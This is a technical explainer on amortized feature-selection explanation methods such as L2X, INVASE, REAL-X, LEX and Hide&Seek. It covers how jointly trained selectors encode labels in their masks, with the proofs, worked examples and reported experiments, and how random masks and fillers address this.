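The selector reads the whole image, so it can work out the digit itself. Suppose it reserves ten pixels, one for each digit, and shows the predictor the one for 3 whenever the image is a 3. The predictor then only has to learn which pixel goes with which digit, and it can ignore the pixel's value. Joint training allows this because it adjusts both networks to raise the same likelihood, regardless of whether the predictor uses the pixels' values or their positions.

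A mask can easily carry enough information to encode the predicted class. A mask that shows one of 784 pixels can take 784 forms, so it can carry 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. To read the code, the predictor must know which features are hidden. INVASE gives it the mask directly. L2X sets hidden features to zero, which reveals the mask because a continuous feature is practically never exactly zero. Ellinson and colleagues point out that any other fixed value would have the same effect.

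Jethani and colleagues prove that a code of this kind is the best solution to the training problem when the instance fully determines the label. Their Lemma 1 also assumes that the label has no more possible values than the instance has features, and that the penalty rises with every feature shown. Under these conditions, the optimal jointly trained selector shows at most one feature per instance.

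The proof counts masks. The number of masks that show at most n of d features is

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + ... + C(d, n),

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of d. For n = 1 this is 1 + d, which is more than K, so every label can have a mask of its own. The selector works out the label and sends the matching mask, and the predictor translates the mask back into the label. The predictions are then perfect, so showing more features can't improve them and only adds to the penalty.

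The count includes the empty mask, so a method with a sparsity penalty can select no features for one label. Jethani and colleagues saw signs of this in a jointly trained method they built for comparison, which selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7.

Most real labels are noisy, so the best forecast is a probability. Another lemma in the same paper extends the counting argument to this case by giving each probability its own mask. The heart failure records in Yoon's INVASE experiments had 31 features, which allow 32 masks with at most one feature and 497 with at most two. Encoding a patient's risk of death to the nearest percent takes 101 masks, so a selector could do it by showing at most two features, even if neither is related to the risk.

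These lemmas describe the result of perfect training, and real training can stop well short of it. INVASE's accuracy on the digits fell from 93.1 percent with its own predictor to 50.3 percent with the separate one. Some of this drop probably comes from the separate predictor having trained on a very different kind of mask, although it looks like encoding too. Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that hardly varies can't carry much information.

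### Why switch features disappear

Lemma 2 covers a milder form of encoding, in which the selector shows values that matter, but not all of them. It assumes that a decision tree generates the label. The features at the branching points determine which leaf applies, and each leaf has its own formula with its own set of features. Syn4 is a tree of this kind, with X11 as its only branching point.

According to the lemma, joint training with a sparsity penalty favors leaving out the switch feature. Jethani and colleagues prove this by comparing two selectors, one that shows the features of the active leaf together with the switch and one that shows only the leaf's features. On Syn4, where the switch is X11, a predictor that receives only X1 and X2 can infer from the mask that X11 is negative and apply the right formula. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the one that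 omits X11 uses one fewer feature per instance, so it has a lower penalized loss at any positive λ.

This argument holds only if the leaves use different sets of features, since otherwise the mask wouldn't reveal the active leaf. It applies less directly to L2X, which has no penalty on the number of selected features. If k is larger than the number of features in the leaf, L2X can select the switch too, and leaving it out doesn't improve the objective. Leaving it out becomes an advantage when the user looks for the smallest k that still predicts well.

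### The three bits under joint training

In the three-bit example, the right explanation is the switch c and whichever of a and b it points to, but joint training can produce a very different one.

The probability that y = 1 is 0.9 for half of the instances and 0.1 for the other half. The selector receives all three bits, which determine which case applies. It can select no features when y is probably 1 and only a when y is probably 0. The predictor then outputs 0.9 for an empty mask and 0.1 when a is selected, whatever the value of a. These are the best possible predictions, and they use half a feature on average.

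The table compares this code with the correct explanation and with the selector that only drops the switch. Its last column gives the expected log-likelihood for someone who predicts from the values shown without knowing how the selector chose them.

| What the mask shows | Average size | Jointly trained predictor | Values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c with a if c = 1; c with b if c = 0 | 2 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
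| a if c = 1; b if c = 0 | 1 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| nothing if y is probably 1; a if y is probably 0 | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.652 |

With the sparsity penalty, the total loss is 0.325 + 2λ for the right explanation and 0.325 + 0.5λ for the code. The code has the lower loss at any positive λ, so tuning λ can't fix this. Showing nothing gives a loss of 0.693. The right explanation improves on that only while λ is below 0.184, whereas the code does so up to λ = 0.736.

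The code can also mislead a reader about the direction of the evidence. Take a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so y follows b and is probably 0. The mask shows only a = 1, which on its own raises the probability of y = 1 to 0.7, but the predictor's forecast for y = 1 is 0.1. When all three bits are 1, the forecast for y = 1 is 0.9 and the explanation is empty.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by asking whether the selector's choice adds anything to the values shown. Let E_S be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the subset S for an instance, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, with positive probability, it shows a subset S whose values leave y and E_S dependent. In terms of forecasts, this means that

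p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ p(y | x_S).

The right side is the forecast from the values alone, while the left side also conditions on the selector's choice to show them. In the three-bit code, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7 given a = 1, but it falls to 0.1 given that the selector also chose to show only a, so the explanation is encoding.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions to hold together:

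- The values shown don't settle whether the selector would choose this subset.
- For the same values, the label has a different distribution when the selector chooses the subset than when it doesn't.

The right explanation of the three-bit data fails the first condition. It always shows c, and c determines which pair the selector chooses, so knowing the choice adds nothing to the values shown. A selector could instead show a when some irrelevant noise feature is positive and b when it is negative. Nobody could predict its choice from the values shown, but the choice has no bearing on the label, so this explanation isn't encoding either.

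An explanation that is free of encoding isn't necessarily a good one. A selector that always shows c is free of encoding, but c alone is useless for predicting the label. The definition guarantees only that the mask doesn't hide any information about the label that was used to choose it. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) calls nearly the same thing label leakage. It also defines feature leakage, in which the mask reveals something about the values of hidden features. The selector driven by noise would have feature leakage, because its choice reveals whether the hidden noise feature is positive, but it would have no label leakage.

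### Position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoding

Puli and colleagues describe three kinds of encoding and show that their definition covers all of them.

In position-based encoding, the selector conveys the answer through which features it shows, regardless of their values. Suppose doctors want to know which signs distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. A selector could show the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair color when it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but a predictor trained on these explanations would be as accurate as one that saw the whole record. The single pixel in the digit experiment worked in much the same way.

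Prediction-based encoding is harder to notice because the values shown agree with the prediction. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the selector uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but it shows "terrible" because that word alone is a stronger sign of a negative review. If the review had called the movie good, the selector would have shown "good" instead. "Terrible" seems a plausible explanation, although it describes the day. It also predicts the label better than it should, because the selector shows it only when the movie was bad.

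Marginal encoding leaves out a switch feature. In the chest pain example, a selector could show either the cardiac imaging or the chest X-ray, depending on the troponin level, without showing troponin itself. The images are relevant, but the reader can't tell why one patient's explanation contains a heart scan and another's an X-ray. The same happens in the three-bit example when the selector drops c. If a = 0 and b = 1, flipping c changes the explanation from b = 1 to a = 0 and reverses the prediction, even though a and b stay the same.

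Puli and colleagues measured how much the choice of features reveals about the label under each kind of encoding, using a version of the three-bit data with two extra noise bits. For the same values shown, they compared the label's distribution when the selector had chosen that subset with its distribution when it had not. The average KL divergence between the two was more than four times as large for position-based encoding as for either of the other kinds. This makes sense because in the other two the values themselves carry part of the information.

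Encoding can arise even when nobody trains a selector. Puli and colleagues construct a network for data with a switch feature, using an attention mechanism to weight the parts of the input. The network predicts as well as possible, and its largest attention weight falls on the feature that the switch points to. Taking that feature as the explanation therefore produces marginal encoding.

### Encoding in text

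Researchers working on explanations of text classifiers found this problem before Jethani and colleagues, and call it degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example, in which the selector shows the first word of a text if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1. The paper also reports degeneration in an experiment on beer reviews. One negative review complained of sediment and compared the beer to swamp water, but the selector showed only a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice. This selector received the predicted label as an extra input, which makes it easier to encode the answer because the selector no longer has to work it out.

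Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an even plainer case. From a favorable review of a beer's appearance, a jointly trained selector chose only a full stop. They say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that such explanations occur but not how often.

They also tested how such a code might start. They trained a selector only to show about 10 percent of each review, with no reward for accurate predictions, and then trained a predictor on the fragments. This predictor reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little sentiment.

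Nothing rewarded this selector for encoding anything, and the new predictor did much worse on reviews outside the training set. Much of the 95 percent was therefore overfitting: the predictor had learned accidental links between fragments and labels. Liu and colleagues argue that joint training can strengthen such links. Once the predictor links full stops to positive reviews, the selector can raise the likelihood by showing full stops in positive reviews, which makes the link real in the selected text.

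Jointly trained selectors don't always hide the answer in their choice of features. The ten words that L2X selected from each movie review must have carried sentiment, since people could usually judge the review's sentiment from them. L2X had to select ten words from every review, so encoding the answer in fewer words would not have improved its training objective.

### How often methods miss the switch

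Ellinson and colleagues extend the result about switch features to more general data. They call a feature a switch if the label depends only on which of several ranges, or cells, its value falls in. Their example is an ice cream stand that makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a hidden temperature means warm weather. Lemma 2 doesn't apply here, because no other feature's selection could reveal the temperature.

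The proof works the same way for any switch. A selector that always shows the switch can be changed to hide it whenever its value lies in one particular cell. The predictor can then infer that cell from the switch being hidden. Since the label depends only on the cell, no information is lost, and the explanation is one feature shorter for every instance in the cell. Hiding the most probable cell reduces the average length most, so a jointly trained pair can miss the switch at a rate equal to that cell's probability and still have a lower loss than the right explanation. In Syn4 to Syn6, X11 is negative half the time, so this rate is 50 percent.

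Ellinson and colleagues stress that the result proves only that such a pair exists. Training may fail to find it, and other codes may hide the switch more often. On Syn4 to Syn6, the selector in Lemma 2 would hide the switch every time.

They then trained each method 20 times on each of these sets and recorded how often it showed X11. The table gives, in percent, their medians next to the results of an earlier test by Jethani and colleagues. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, and Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with random values from the data.

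| Method | Jethani, Syn4 | Jethani, Syn5 | Jethani, Syn6 | Ellinson, median for Syn4 to Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 41.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 | about 51 |
| L2X | 24.3 | 31.2 | 61.5 | about 58 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100 |

The evidence of encoding is strong for INVASE. In tests by Ellinson and colleagues, its median true positive rates on the three data sets were 90, 83 and 90 percent. A selector that omits only X11, and only in one of the two cells, would score 90 percent if that cell has five relevant features and 83.3 percent if it has three. Ellinson and colleagues also calculated that INVASE would have found at least 99.8 percent of the relevant features on each data set if it had always selected X11. Yoon's results on Syn5 follow the same pattern.

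L2X's 58 percent is less informative. Ellinson and colleagues had L2X show five of the eleven features, so X11 would appear 45 percent of the time by chance. L2X also missed many other features, so its failure to show X11 may partly reflect poor selection in general.

The rates also vary too much to treat 50 percent as typical. Jethani and colleagues expected from Lemma 2 that jointly trained methods would never show the switch. They attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimization, and L2X's to a k large enough to include it. When Ellinson and colleagues gave all the features a correlation of 0.1, INVASE showed the switch 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent at a correlation of 0.9. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference.

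A user who looked only at a method's own predictions would not notice the missing switch. When Jethani and colleagues tested four methods on Syn4, INVASE's own predictor had the highest AUROC, 0.803. When they scored the same selections with a separate predictor, INVASE's AUROC fell to 0.740, the lowest of the four.

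## REAL-X: training the predictor on random masks

In L2X and INVASE, the predictor trains on the selector's own masks, so it can learn to associate each mask with a label. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent this. It trains the predictor on masks drawn by coin flips, so the predictor can't adapt to the selector. The selector still learns from the predictor's output.

### The algorithm

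For each training instance, REAL-X flips a fair coin for every feature and shows those that come up heads. If r is the resulting set of features, the predictor q maximizes

E[log q(y | x_r)],

averaged over instances, labels and coin flips. The selector draws a set s from separate feature probabilities p_i, as in INVASE, and maximizes

E[log q(y | x_s) − λ |s|],

Each training step draws both masks for a small batch of instances. It then updates the predictor using only r and the selector using only s, so the selector's choices never affect the predictor.

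The predictor can also be fully trained before the selector starts training. Jethani and colleagues compared the two schedules on Syn4 to Syn6 using EVAL-X, which scores the selected features with a separate predictor trained on random masks. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.004.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) likens REAL-X to INVASE when the labels come from the data and to L2X when they come from a trained model. Senetaire and colleagues point out that with labels from the data, the masks explain the selector and predictor as a combined system, not how the predictor alone reaches its output.

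### Why the predictor can't learn a code

The coin flips have nothing to do with the instance or its label, so during training a hidden feature reveals nothing about y. All 2^d masks are equally likely, and the predictor's objective is therefore the plain average

(1 / 2^d) Σ_S E[log q(y | x_S)].

Each term is a separate forecasting problem with a fixed set of visible features, and its best solution is the true p(y | x_S). Jethani and colleagues conclude that a perfectly trained predictor that is flexible enough gives the correct forecast for every subset. Its input still shows which features are hidden, but this only identifies which of the 2^d problems it has to solve.

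In the three-bit example, one random mask in eight shows only the bit a. When a = 1, the label is 1 in 70 percent of cases, so the predictor learns to forecast 0.7 from that mask. If REAL-X's selector used the code from joint training, which shows either nothing or only a, the predictor would still forecast 0.5 for an empty mask and 0.7 for a = 1. Its predictions would be little better than with no features at all, so the code would no longer be worth using.

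### REBAR gradients

REAL-X's masks are binary, so its selector could learn from the noisy score-function gradient that INVASE uses or from smooth masks like those of L2X. Smooth masks give a less noisy gradient, but for a slightly different problem in which features can be partly shown.

*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a single random bit b, whose probability of being 1 is chosen to minimize the average of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 when b = 0 and 0.3025 when b = 1, so the bit should always be 0. Training with a smooth version of b instead settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, probably because a fractional value of 0.45 would give zero loss, although a real bit can't take that value.

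REBAR uses the smooth mask only to cancel noise. For each feature it takes these steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute z = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u)). Show the feature if z is positive, which happens with probability p.
2. Compute the smooth mask value 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ)). REAL-X uses a temperature τ of 0.1, which keeps most values close to 0 or 1.
3. Draw a second z at random from the values that would have led to the same decision, and compute its smooth mask value too.

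Write h for the log-likelihood that the predictor achieves with a given mask, s for the real mask, v for the first smooth mask and w for the second. The gradient estimate is

[h(s) − h(w)] ∇log π(s | x) + ∇h(v) − ∇h(w).

The first term is the score-function gradient after subtracting the smooth mask's result. INVASE also subtracts a baseline, but it is the same for every mask. REBAR's baseline changes with the mask, so it can cancel more of the noise. Subtracting it also shifts the average of the gradient estimate, and the last two terms correct for that shift.

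In the INVASE example with p = 0.5, the loss was 2.1 with the feature shown and 2.5 with it hidden. Suppose the smooth masks give average losses of 2.12 and 2.47. Subtracting these leaves −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 under INVASE's baseline, so the noisy term becomes very small. It now averages −0.0125, and the other two terms supply the remaining −0.0875 of the true gradient, −0.1. Those two terms are also somewhat noisy, but usually much less so.

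The sparsity penalty doesn't need this treatment, because the expected number of features shown is the sum of the probabilities p_i. According to Tucker and colleagues, REBAR takes twice as much computation per step as the simpler estimators.

### BASE-X, a control for the optimizer

REAL-X differs from INVASE in both its random masks and its REBAR gradients, so the gradients alone might explain any improvement. To rule this out, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which has the same gradients and penalty as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's masks.

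On Syn4 to Syn6, BASE-X selected the switch feature in only 24.5 to 35 percent of instances, while REAL-X always selected it. BASE-X did worse than INVASE on all three datasets. This makes sense if the joint objective favors omitting the switch feature, since a better optimizer would then omit it more often.

### Handwritten digits

For the MNIST test, Jethani and colleagues trained every method on 60,000 images for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on another 10,000. All methods used the same network sizes, with three hidden layers in the selector and two in the predictor.

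For each of the other methods, they chose the λ that gave the smallest explanations whose accuracy, measured with the method's own predictor, was within 5 percent of the full network's. The same rule had selected a single pixel for L2X.

| Method | Chosen setting | Accuracy with own predictor | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | λ = 5 | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | λ = 10 | 92.8% | 56.9% |
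| INVASE | λ = 10 | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | k = 1 | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most informative. Their own accuracies are only one point apart, but their EVAL-X accuracies differ by 30 points, and the optimizer can't be the reason. REAL-X's selections also look sensible because they lie along the digit's strokes or in areas that distinguish one digit from another.

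Two things make the gap harder to interpret. The rule gave REAL-X a lower penalty than BASE-X, so REAL-X may have shown more pixels. EVAL-X also trains its predictor exactly as REAL-X does, so REAL-X's selector was in effect trained for this test. A scorer built on a different principle might give a smaller gap, although the gap would be unlikely to vanish.

REAL-X itself drops seven points under EVAL-X. If both predictors had learned the true p(y | x_S), they would give the same predictions and there would be no drop. The selector trains against one predictor, so it probably also learns to choose pixels on which that predictor is right by accident. Random masks stop the predictor from adapting to the selector, but the selector can still exploit the predictor's mistakes.

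The values of λ in the table can't be literal penalties per pixel. Seeing the whole image raises the average log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, so with a penalty of 5 per pixel the best explanation would always be empty. The penalty was probably averaged over the 784 pixels, so λ = 5 would penalize each pixel by about 0.006.

### Chest X-rays

The second image test used 5,600 chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection. About half showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the rest were normal. Doctors can diagnose the condition by comparing the greatest widths of the heart and chest cavity, so a good explanation should show the edges of both. Jethani and colleagues trained on 5,000 images, tested on 300 and had the selectors choose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. The size rule was the same as for the digits.

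The full network was 78 percent accurate, and every method reached at least 73 percent with its own predictor. Under EVAL-X, L2X fell to 54.0 percent, INVASE to 52.3 percent and BASE-X to 51.7 percent. With 300 test images, none of these is clearly better than guessing. REAL-X scored higher than all three.

Two radiologists then each ranked the four methods' selections for 50 randomly chosen test images by whether the selections gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly. The selections were shown in random order, and ties were allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, so REAL-X came first or tied for first in at least 92 of the 100 rankings.

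This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on a predictor trained on random masks. But the radiologists compared the explanations only with each other, so ranking first doesn't prove that the visible blocks were enough for a diagnosis. The explanations could also differ in size, and a larger one has a better chance of including the edges of the heart.

### Very sparse masks and too many subsets

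Masks drawn by fair coin flips show about half of the features, while a useful explanation often shows far fewer. A random mask for an MNIST image shows 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Training on 60,000 images for 500 epochs uses 30 million such masks, and almost certainly none of them shows fewer than 300 pixels. If the selector then shows 30, the predictor has to work with far fewer pixels than it saw in training. The proof that it learns the correct prediction for every subset assumes perfect training, which no real dataset can provide for masks this rare.

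The problem is milder with few features. On Syn4, predicting an instance's label requires three or five of the eleven features. Of the random masks, 8 percent show exactly three features and 23 percent show exactly five, but each subset still comes up only about five times in a pass through 10,000 instances.

Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions on Syn1 to Syn6 got worse quickly as λ increased, and were best when the selector showed the most features. They suggest that the predictor does poorly on masks much sparser than those it trained on. This is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate that cause, because a high λ also makes the selector drop features that matter. They also had to lower λ when they increased the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 instances, so a value tuned on a small sample may not suit a larger one.

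The predictor also has to handle every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. With eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could compare a single predictor with 2,048 separate networks, one per subset. The single predictor's AUROCs were 0.001 to 0.027 lower. This comparison is not possible for an image with 784 pixels.

The coins can also be biased, because the argument against codes only requires the masks to be independent of the instance and its label. A user could therefore draw more small masks during training. Puli and colleagues similarly draw only masks that an explanation might use when they train a predictor for scoring explanations.

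### Encoding under a tight size limit

Random masks stop the predictor from learning to read a code, but the selector still receives the whole instance. If the selector can't show every feature that matters, its choice may depend on a feature that it hides. The three-bit example shows when this happens.

Assume that the predictor gives the correct forecast for every subset, and take a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so y = 1 has probability 0.9. Showing a and c gives a forecast of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.325. Showing only a gives a forecast of 0.7 and a loss of

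−(0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.441.

Showing only b gives a forecast of 0.3 and a loss of 1.119, which is worse than the 0.693 for showing nothing. Showing only c also gives 0.693. With the penalty, the options worth considering are these:

| Shown | Loss | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.725 | 0.925 |
| a | 0.441 | 0.491 | 0.641 | 0.741 |
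| nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Adding c to a reduces the loss by 0.116, so the right pair is the best choice only while λ is below about 0.116. Showing a instead of nothing reduces the loss by 0.252, so a alone is best when λ is between about 0.116 and 0.252. Above that, the best explanation is empty. This improves on joint training, under which the right pair isn't the best choice at any positive λ.

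In the middle range, the explanation is a marginal encoding because the switch determines which bit appears but never appears itself. The predictor doesn't benefit from this as it would in joint training, because it predicts 0.7 from a = 1 no matter how the selector chose a.

When a and b are equal, as in half of all instances, the thresholds stay the same but the best explanation is no longer unique. Suppose both are 1. Either bit alone gives a forecast of 0.7 and a loss of 0.441, so in the middle range the selector can show either. Below 0.116, two pairs tie, because a and b together predict the label just as well as the switch and the bit it points to do. REAL-X can then leave out the switch without increasing the loss.

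The encoding persists in the middle range despite the ties. When a and b differ, the selector has to show the one that c points to, since the other suggests the wrong label. When they are equal, both have the value that y probably takes. The visible bit therefore matches the label with probability 0.9 however the selector breaks ties, although the bit's value alone justifies a probability of only 0.7.

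Puli and colleagues found this behavior on simulated data with a switch feature. When they limited REAL-X to one feature, its explanations matched the marginal encoding on at least 80 percent of inputs. In the version with only bits, ties could explain many of the mismatches, since a selector that broke ties without regard to the switch would match on 75 percent of inputs on average. In this test they searched directly for the best allowed subset instead of training a selector, so the objective is at fault, not poor training.

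They also tested REAL-X on images made of four patches. The two on the left contained a color, and each of the two on the right contained a photograph of a cat or a dog. If the color was blue, the label came from the upper photograph, and if it was red, from the lower one. A correct explanation needs a color patch and a photograph, but REAL-X could show only one patch. On every image, it showed the photograph that determined the label and hid the color.

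Both tests forced REAL-X to use one feature where two were needed, so they don't indicate how often it encodes in ordinary use. On Syn4 to Syn6, where the penalty allowed enough features to include the switch, REAL-X always selected it. But on real data nobody knows how many features are needed, and the usual ways of choosing the number can set it too low.

In the three-bit example, the image tests' rule of selecting the smallest explanation with nearly full accuracy would keep only the encoding bit and omit the switch. Given all three bits, a predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Given only the encoding bit, REAL-X's predictor predicts that y equals that bit's value, which is also right 90 percent of the time. The expected log-likelihood falls from −0.325 to −0.441 when the switch is omitted, so it is a safer basis for choosing λ than accuracy.

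## What replaces the hidden features

INVASE and REAL-X replace hidden features with zeros. Covert and colleagues note that most models need every feature to make a prediction, so a hidden feature usually can't just be left out. Text is a partial exception, since some models accept inputs of any length and can be given fewer words. Another option is to train a separate model for each subset of features, but this is feasible only when there are few features.

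Under Covert and colleagues' test, a method removes a feature only if the output stays the same whatever the hidden value was. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a large object, such as a mountain, remains recognizable. LIME fails it on tabular data, where it replaces a category with a different one drawn at random. If the feature is a yes or no answer, the replacement is always the opposite answer, which reveals the original.

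### Two blood pressure readings

Suppose a patient's record contains a blood pressure reading from each arm, x1 and x2. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One patient has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.9, and the explanation shows x1 and hides x2. Among patients with x1 = 2, x2 averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

The table shows the outputs of two models for x1 = 2 under three fillers. One is a risk score that outputs x2. The other is a warning system that alerts the doctor if the two readings differ by more than 1.5, which happens for 0.08 percent of patients.

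| Replacement for x2 | Average risk score | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| zero, which is also the mean | 0 | 100% |
| random draw from all patients | 0 | 69% |
| random draw from patients with x1 = 2 | 1.8 | 0.15% |

Filling in zeros or means shows only what the model would output for this one altered patient. That is useful if the filler is a meaningful reference point, such as a normal reading. But 0 is more than four standard deviations below the value expected from x1, so hardly any patient has readings of 2 and 0, and the warning results from the filler.

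A hidden reading can be replaced with that of a random patient, which is a draw from the feature's own distribution, called its marginal distribution. Averaging the model's output over such draws gives an interventional explanation, which describes how the model behaves when the shown values stay fixed and the others change. For the risk score, this correctly shows that the model doesn't use x1. But it creates unrealistic pairs of readings. If every patient's x2 came from someone else, the share of patients with a warning would rise from 0.08 percent to 29 percent.

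When a method hides several features, it can take all the replacements from one random patient or draw each separately. Separate draws also break the correlations among the hidden features.

A conditional draw takes x2 only from patients who share the visible reading. This shows what the visible values reveal about the output, which is the question behind the formal aim. Covert and colleagues argue that only this approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the warning system, for example, the warning rates given x1 should average to the overall rate of 0.08 percent, but under marginal draws they average to 29 percent.

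With conditional draws, x1 gets credit for predicting the risk score, although the model never uses x1. Conditional draws also require the distribution of any set of hidden features given any set of visible ones. For images, estimating these distributions usually takes a generative model, whose errors affect the explanation.

### A marker for missing values

Another option is a special token, a value that means "missing." It can be zero, a number outside the normal range, or an extra input that marks which features are hidden. The predictor must be trained on inputs with missing features, because a model that has never encountered the token can't interpret it. Given x1 = 2 and a missing x2, such a predictor can learn to output a risk score of 1.8, which is its prediction conditional on x1, without sampling any values for x2.

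Tokens make encoding easy under joint training. Even without joint training, they can be hard to learn from. For example, if zero means "missing" and x1 = 2, the best risk score jumps from 1.8 when x2 is exactly 0 to 0.01 when x2 is 0.01. Senetaire and colleagues point out that neural networks have trouble approximating such jumps.

A token outside the data's range avoids this jump, and Jethani and colleagues recommended one, although they used zeros in their experiments. Senetaire and colleagues tested this advice by training predictors on random masks with different constants. On Syn6, they tried constants from −10 to 9, and both the selections and the predictions got much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1. But on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a constant of 3 worked best and 0 did poorly. On photographs of faces, the constant made no difference. A user would therefore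 have to test several constants, which is difficult without knowing the right explanations.

### LEX treats the mask as an unrecorded variable

Senetaire and colleagues built their general probabilistic model, LEX (short for "latent variable as explanation"), around the choice of filler. A latent variable is one that a statistical model assumes but the data doesn't record. Here it is the mask. LEX describes each prediction in three steps:

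1. The selector draws a mask s from its distribution π(s | x).
2. A fill-in rule draws values for the hidden features, which gives a complete instance x̃.
3. The predictor forecasts the label from x̃ with probability q(y | x̃).

The model's forecast is the average over all masks and fill-ins. With a sparsity penalty, training maximizes

log E[q(y | x̃)] − λ E[|s|],

summed over the training instances. Users who prefer a fixed size can drop the penalty and have the selector draw only masks of that size.

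L2X, INVASE and REAL-X maximize the average of the logarithm instead of the logarithm of the average. Suppose two equally likely masks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average forecast is 0.5, so its log-likelihood is −0.693, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.204. The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so these older methods maximize a lower bound on the likelihood. LEX comes closer to the true value by drawing ten masks per instance and averaging the resulting forecasts before taking the logarithm. The forecast then comes from a mixture of masks, which is a drawback for a reader because there may be no single mask that accounts for it.

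Statisticians call filling in a fixed value single imputation and filling in random values multiple imputation. Senetaire and colleagues recommend random values that approximate the conditional distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. One of their methods sorts the training data into clusters. For the blood pressure readings, one cluster might contain patients with two high readings and another those with two low ones. A visible reading of 2 fits the first cluster, so the method draws the hidden reading from that cluster. A simpler version copies the hidden values from a random instance and ignores the visible ones.

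They compared random fillers with zeros under joint training, as in L2X and INVASE, and with zeros under REAL-X's random masks. To make the comparison fair, every method showed the same number of features. The results differ between the three kinds of data:

- **Syn4 to Syn6.** Random fillers gave the most accurate selections once the explanation size came close to five, the largest number of relevant features, although the results on Syn5 varied more between runs. The features in these sets are independent, so conditional and marginal draws are the same. The test therefore supports random fillers over fixed ones, but not conditional draws over marginal ones.
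- **Paired images.** Each image shows a handwritten digit next to a piece of clothing, in random order, and the label is the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing is an error. With about 10 percent of the pixels shown, approximately conditional draws led to fewer such errors than either use of zeros, and fewer than LIME or SHAP, with similar accuracy.
- **Faces.** The task is to predict whether a person is smiling, and the right pixels are assumed to lie in a box around the mouth. Random fillers did no better than constants.

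The result on faces may be due to a difference in training. For the synthetic data and the paired images, the predictor and selector were trained together, except in the REAL-X version. For the faces, the predictor was trained beforehand and kept fixed, so it couldn't learn a code from the selector, and there was less need for random fillers to prevent one.

The paired images also show that REAL-X's random masks don't always stop the selector from revealing the answer through the shape of its mask. When hidden pixels were set to −1 and 5 percent of the pixels were shown, the selected pixels formed the shape of the digit in both halves of the image, including the half with the clothing. A predictor that recognizes digits by their shape probably also responds to the outline of the mask.

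### Hide&Seek replaces part of every feature

Hide&Seek uses random fillers too, but its mask values can be fractions. For each feature j, the selector outputs a number m_j between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x'_j,

where x'_j is a random draw from that feature's own distribution. Ellinson and colleagues obtain these draws by shuffling each column of the training data separately. If a reading is 2, the random draw is −1 and the mask value is 0.7, the predictor receives 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. It doesn't receive the mask.

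The fractions make training simple. A small change in m_j changes z_j by x_j − x'_j times as much, which is 3 times in this example. The gradient can therefore pass from the prediction through z to the selector, and both networks can train together by ordinary gradient descent, without Gumbel noise, score-function gradients or REBAR. LEX can't do this with conditional draws, because its fill-in rule depends on exactly which features are visible. Instead, it draws binary masks and uses the gradient of a smooth version.

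The loss is the negative log-likelihood plus λ times the average mask value. Ellinson and colleagues raise λ during training according to

λ_t = (t / T)² λ_max,

where t is the current epoch and T the total number. On the synthetic data they use 500 epochs and a maximum of 0.3, so λ is only 0.012 after 100 epochs and 0.075 halfway through. Like Sun's gradual increase for INVASE, this gives the predictor time to learn before the penalty takes effect.

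The results depend heavily on how λ grows during training. Averaged over Syn1 to Syn6, the true positive rate was 78.4 percent with linear growth, 97.7 percent with quadratic growth and 98.9 percent with fifth-power growth. But with the fifth power, the false discovery rate rose from 2.5 to 6.7 percent, because λ was high for only a short time at the end.

### Reading a fractional mask

Ellinson and colleagues compare the mask to a dimmer dial. For readers who want a subset of features, they use a 0.5 cutoff to set each mask value to on or off, but the predictor did not receive that subset.

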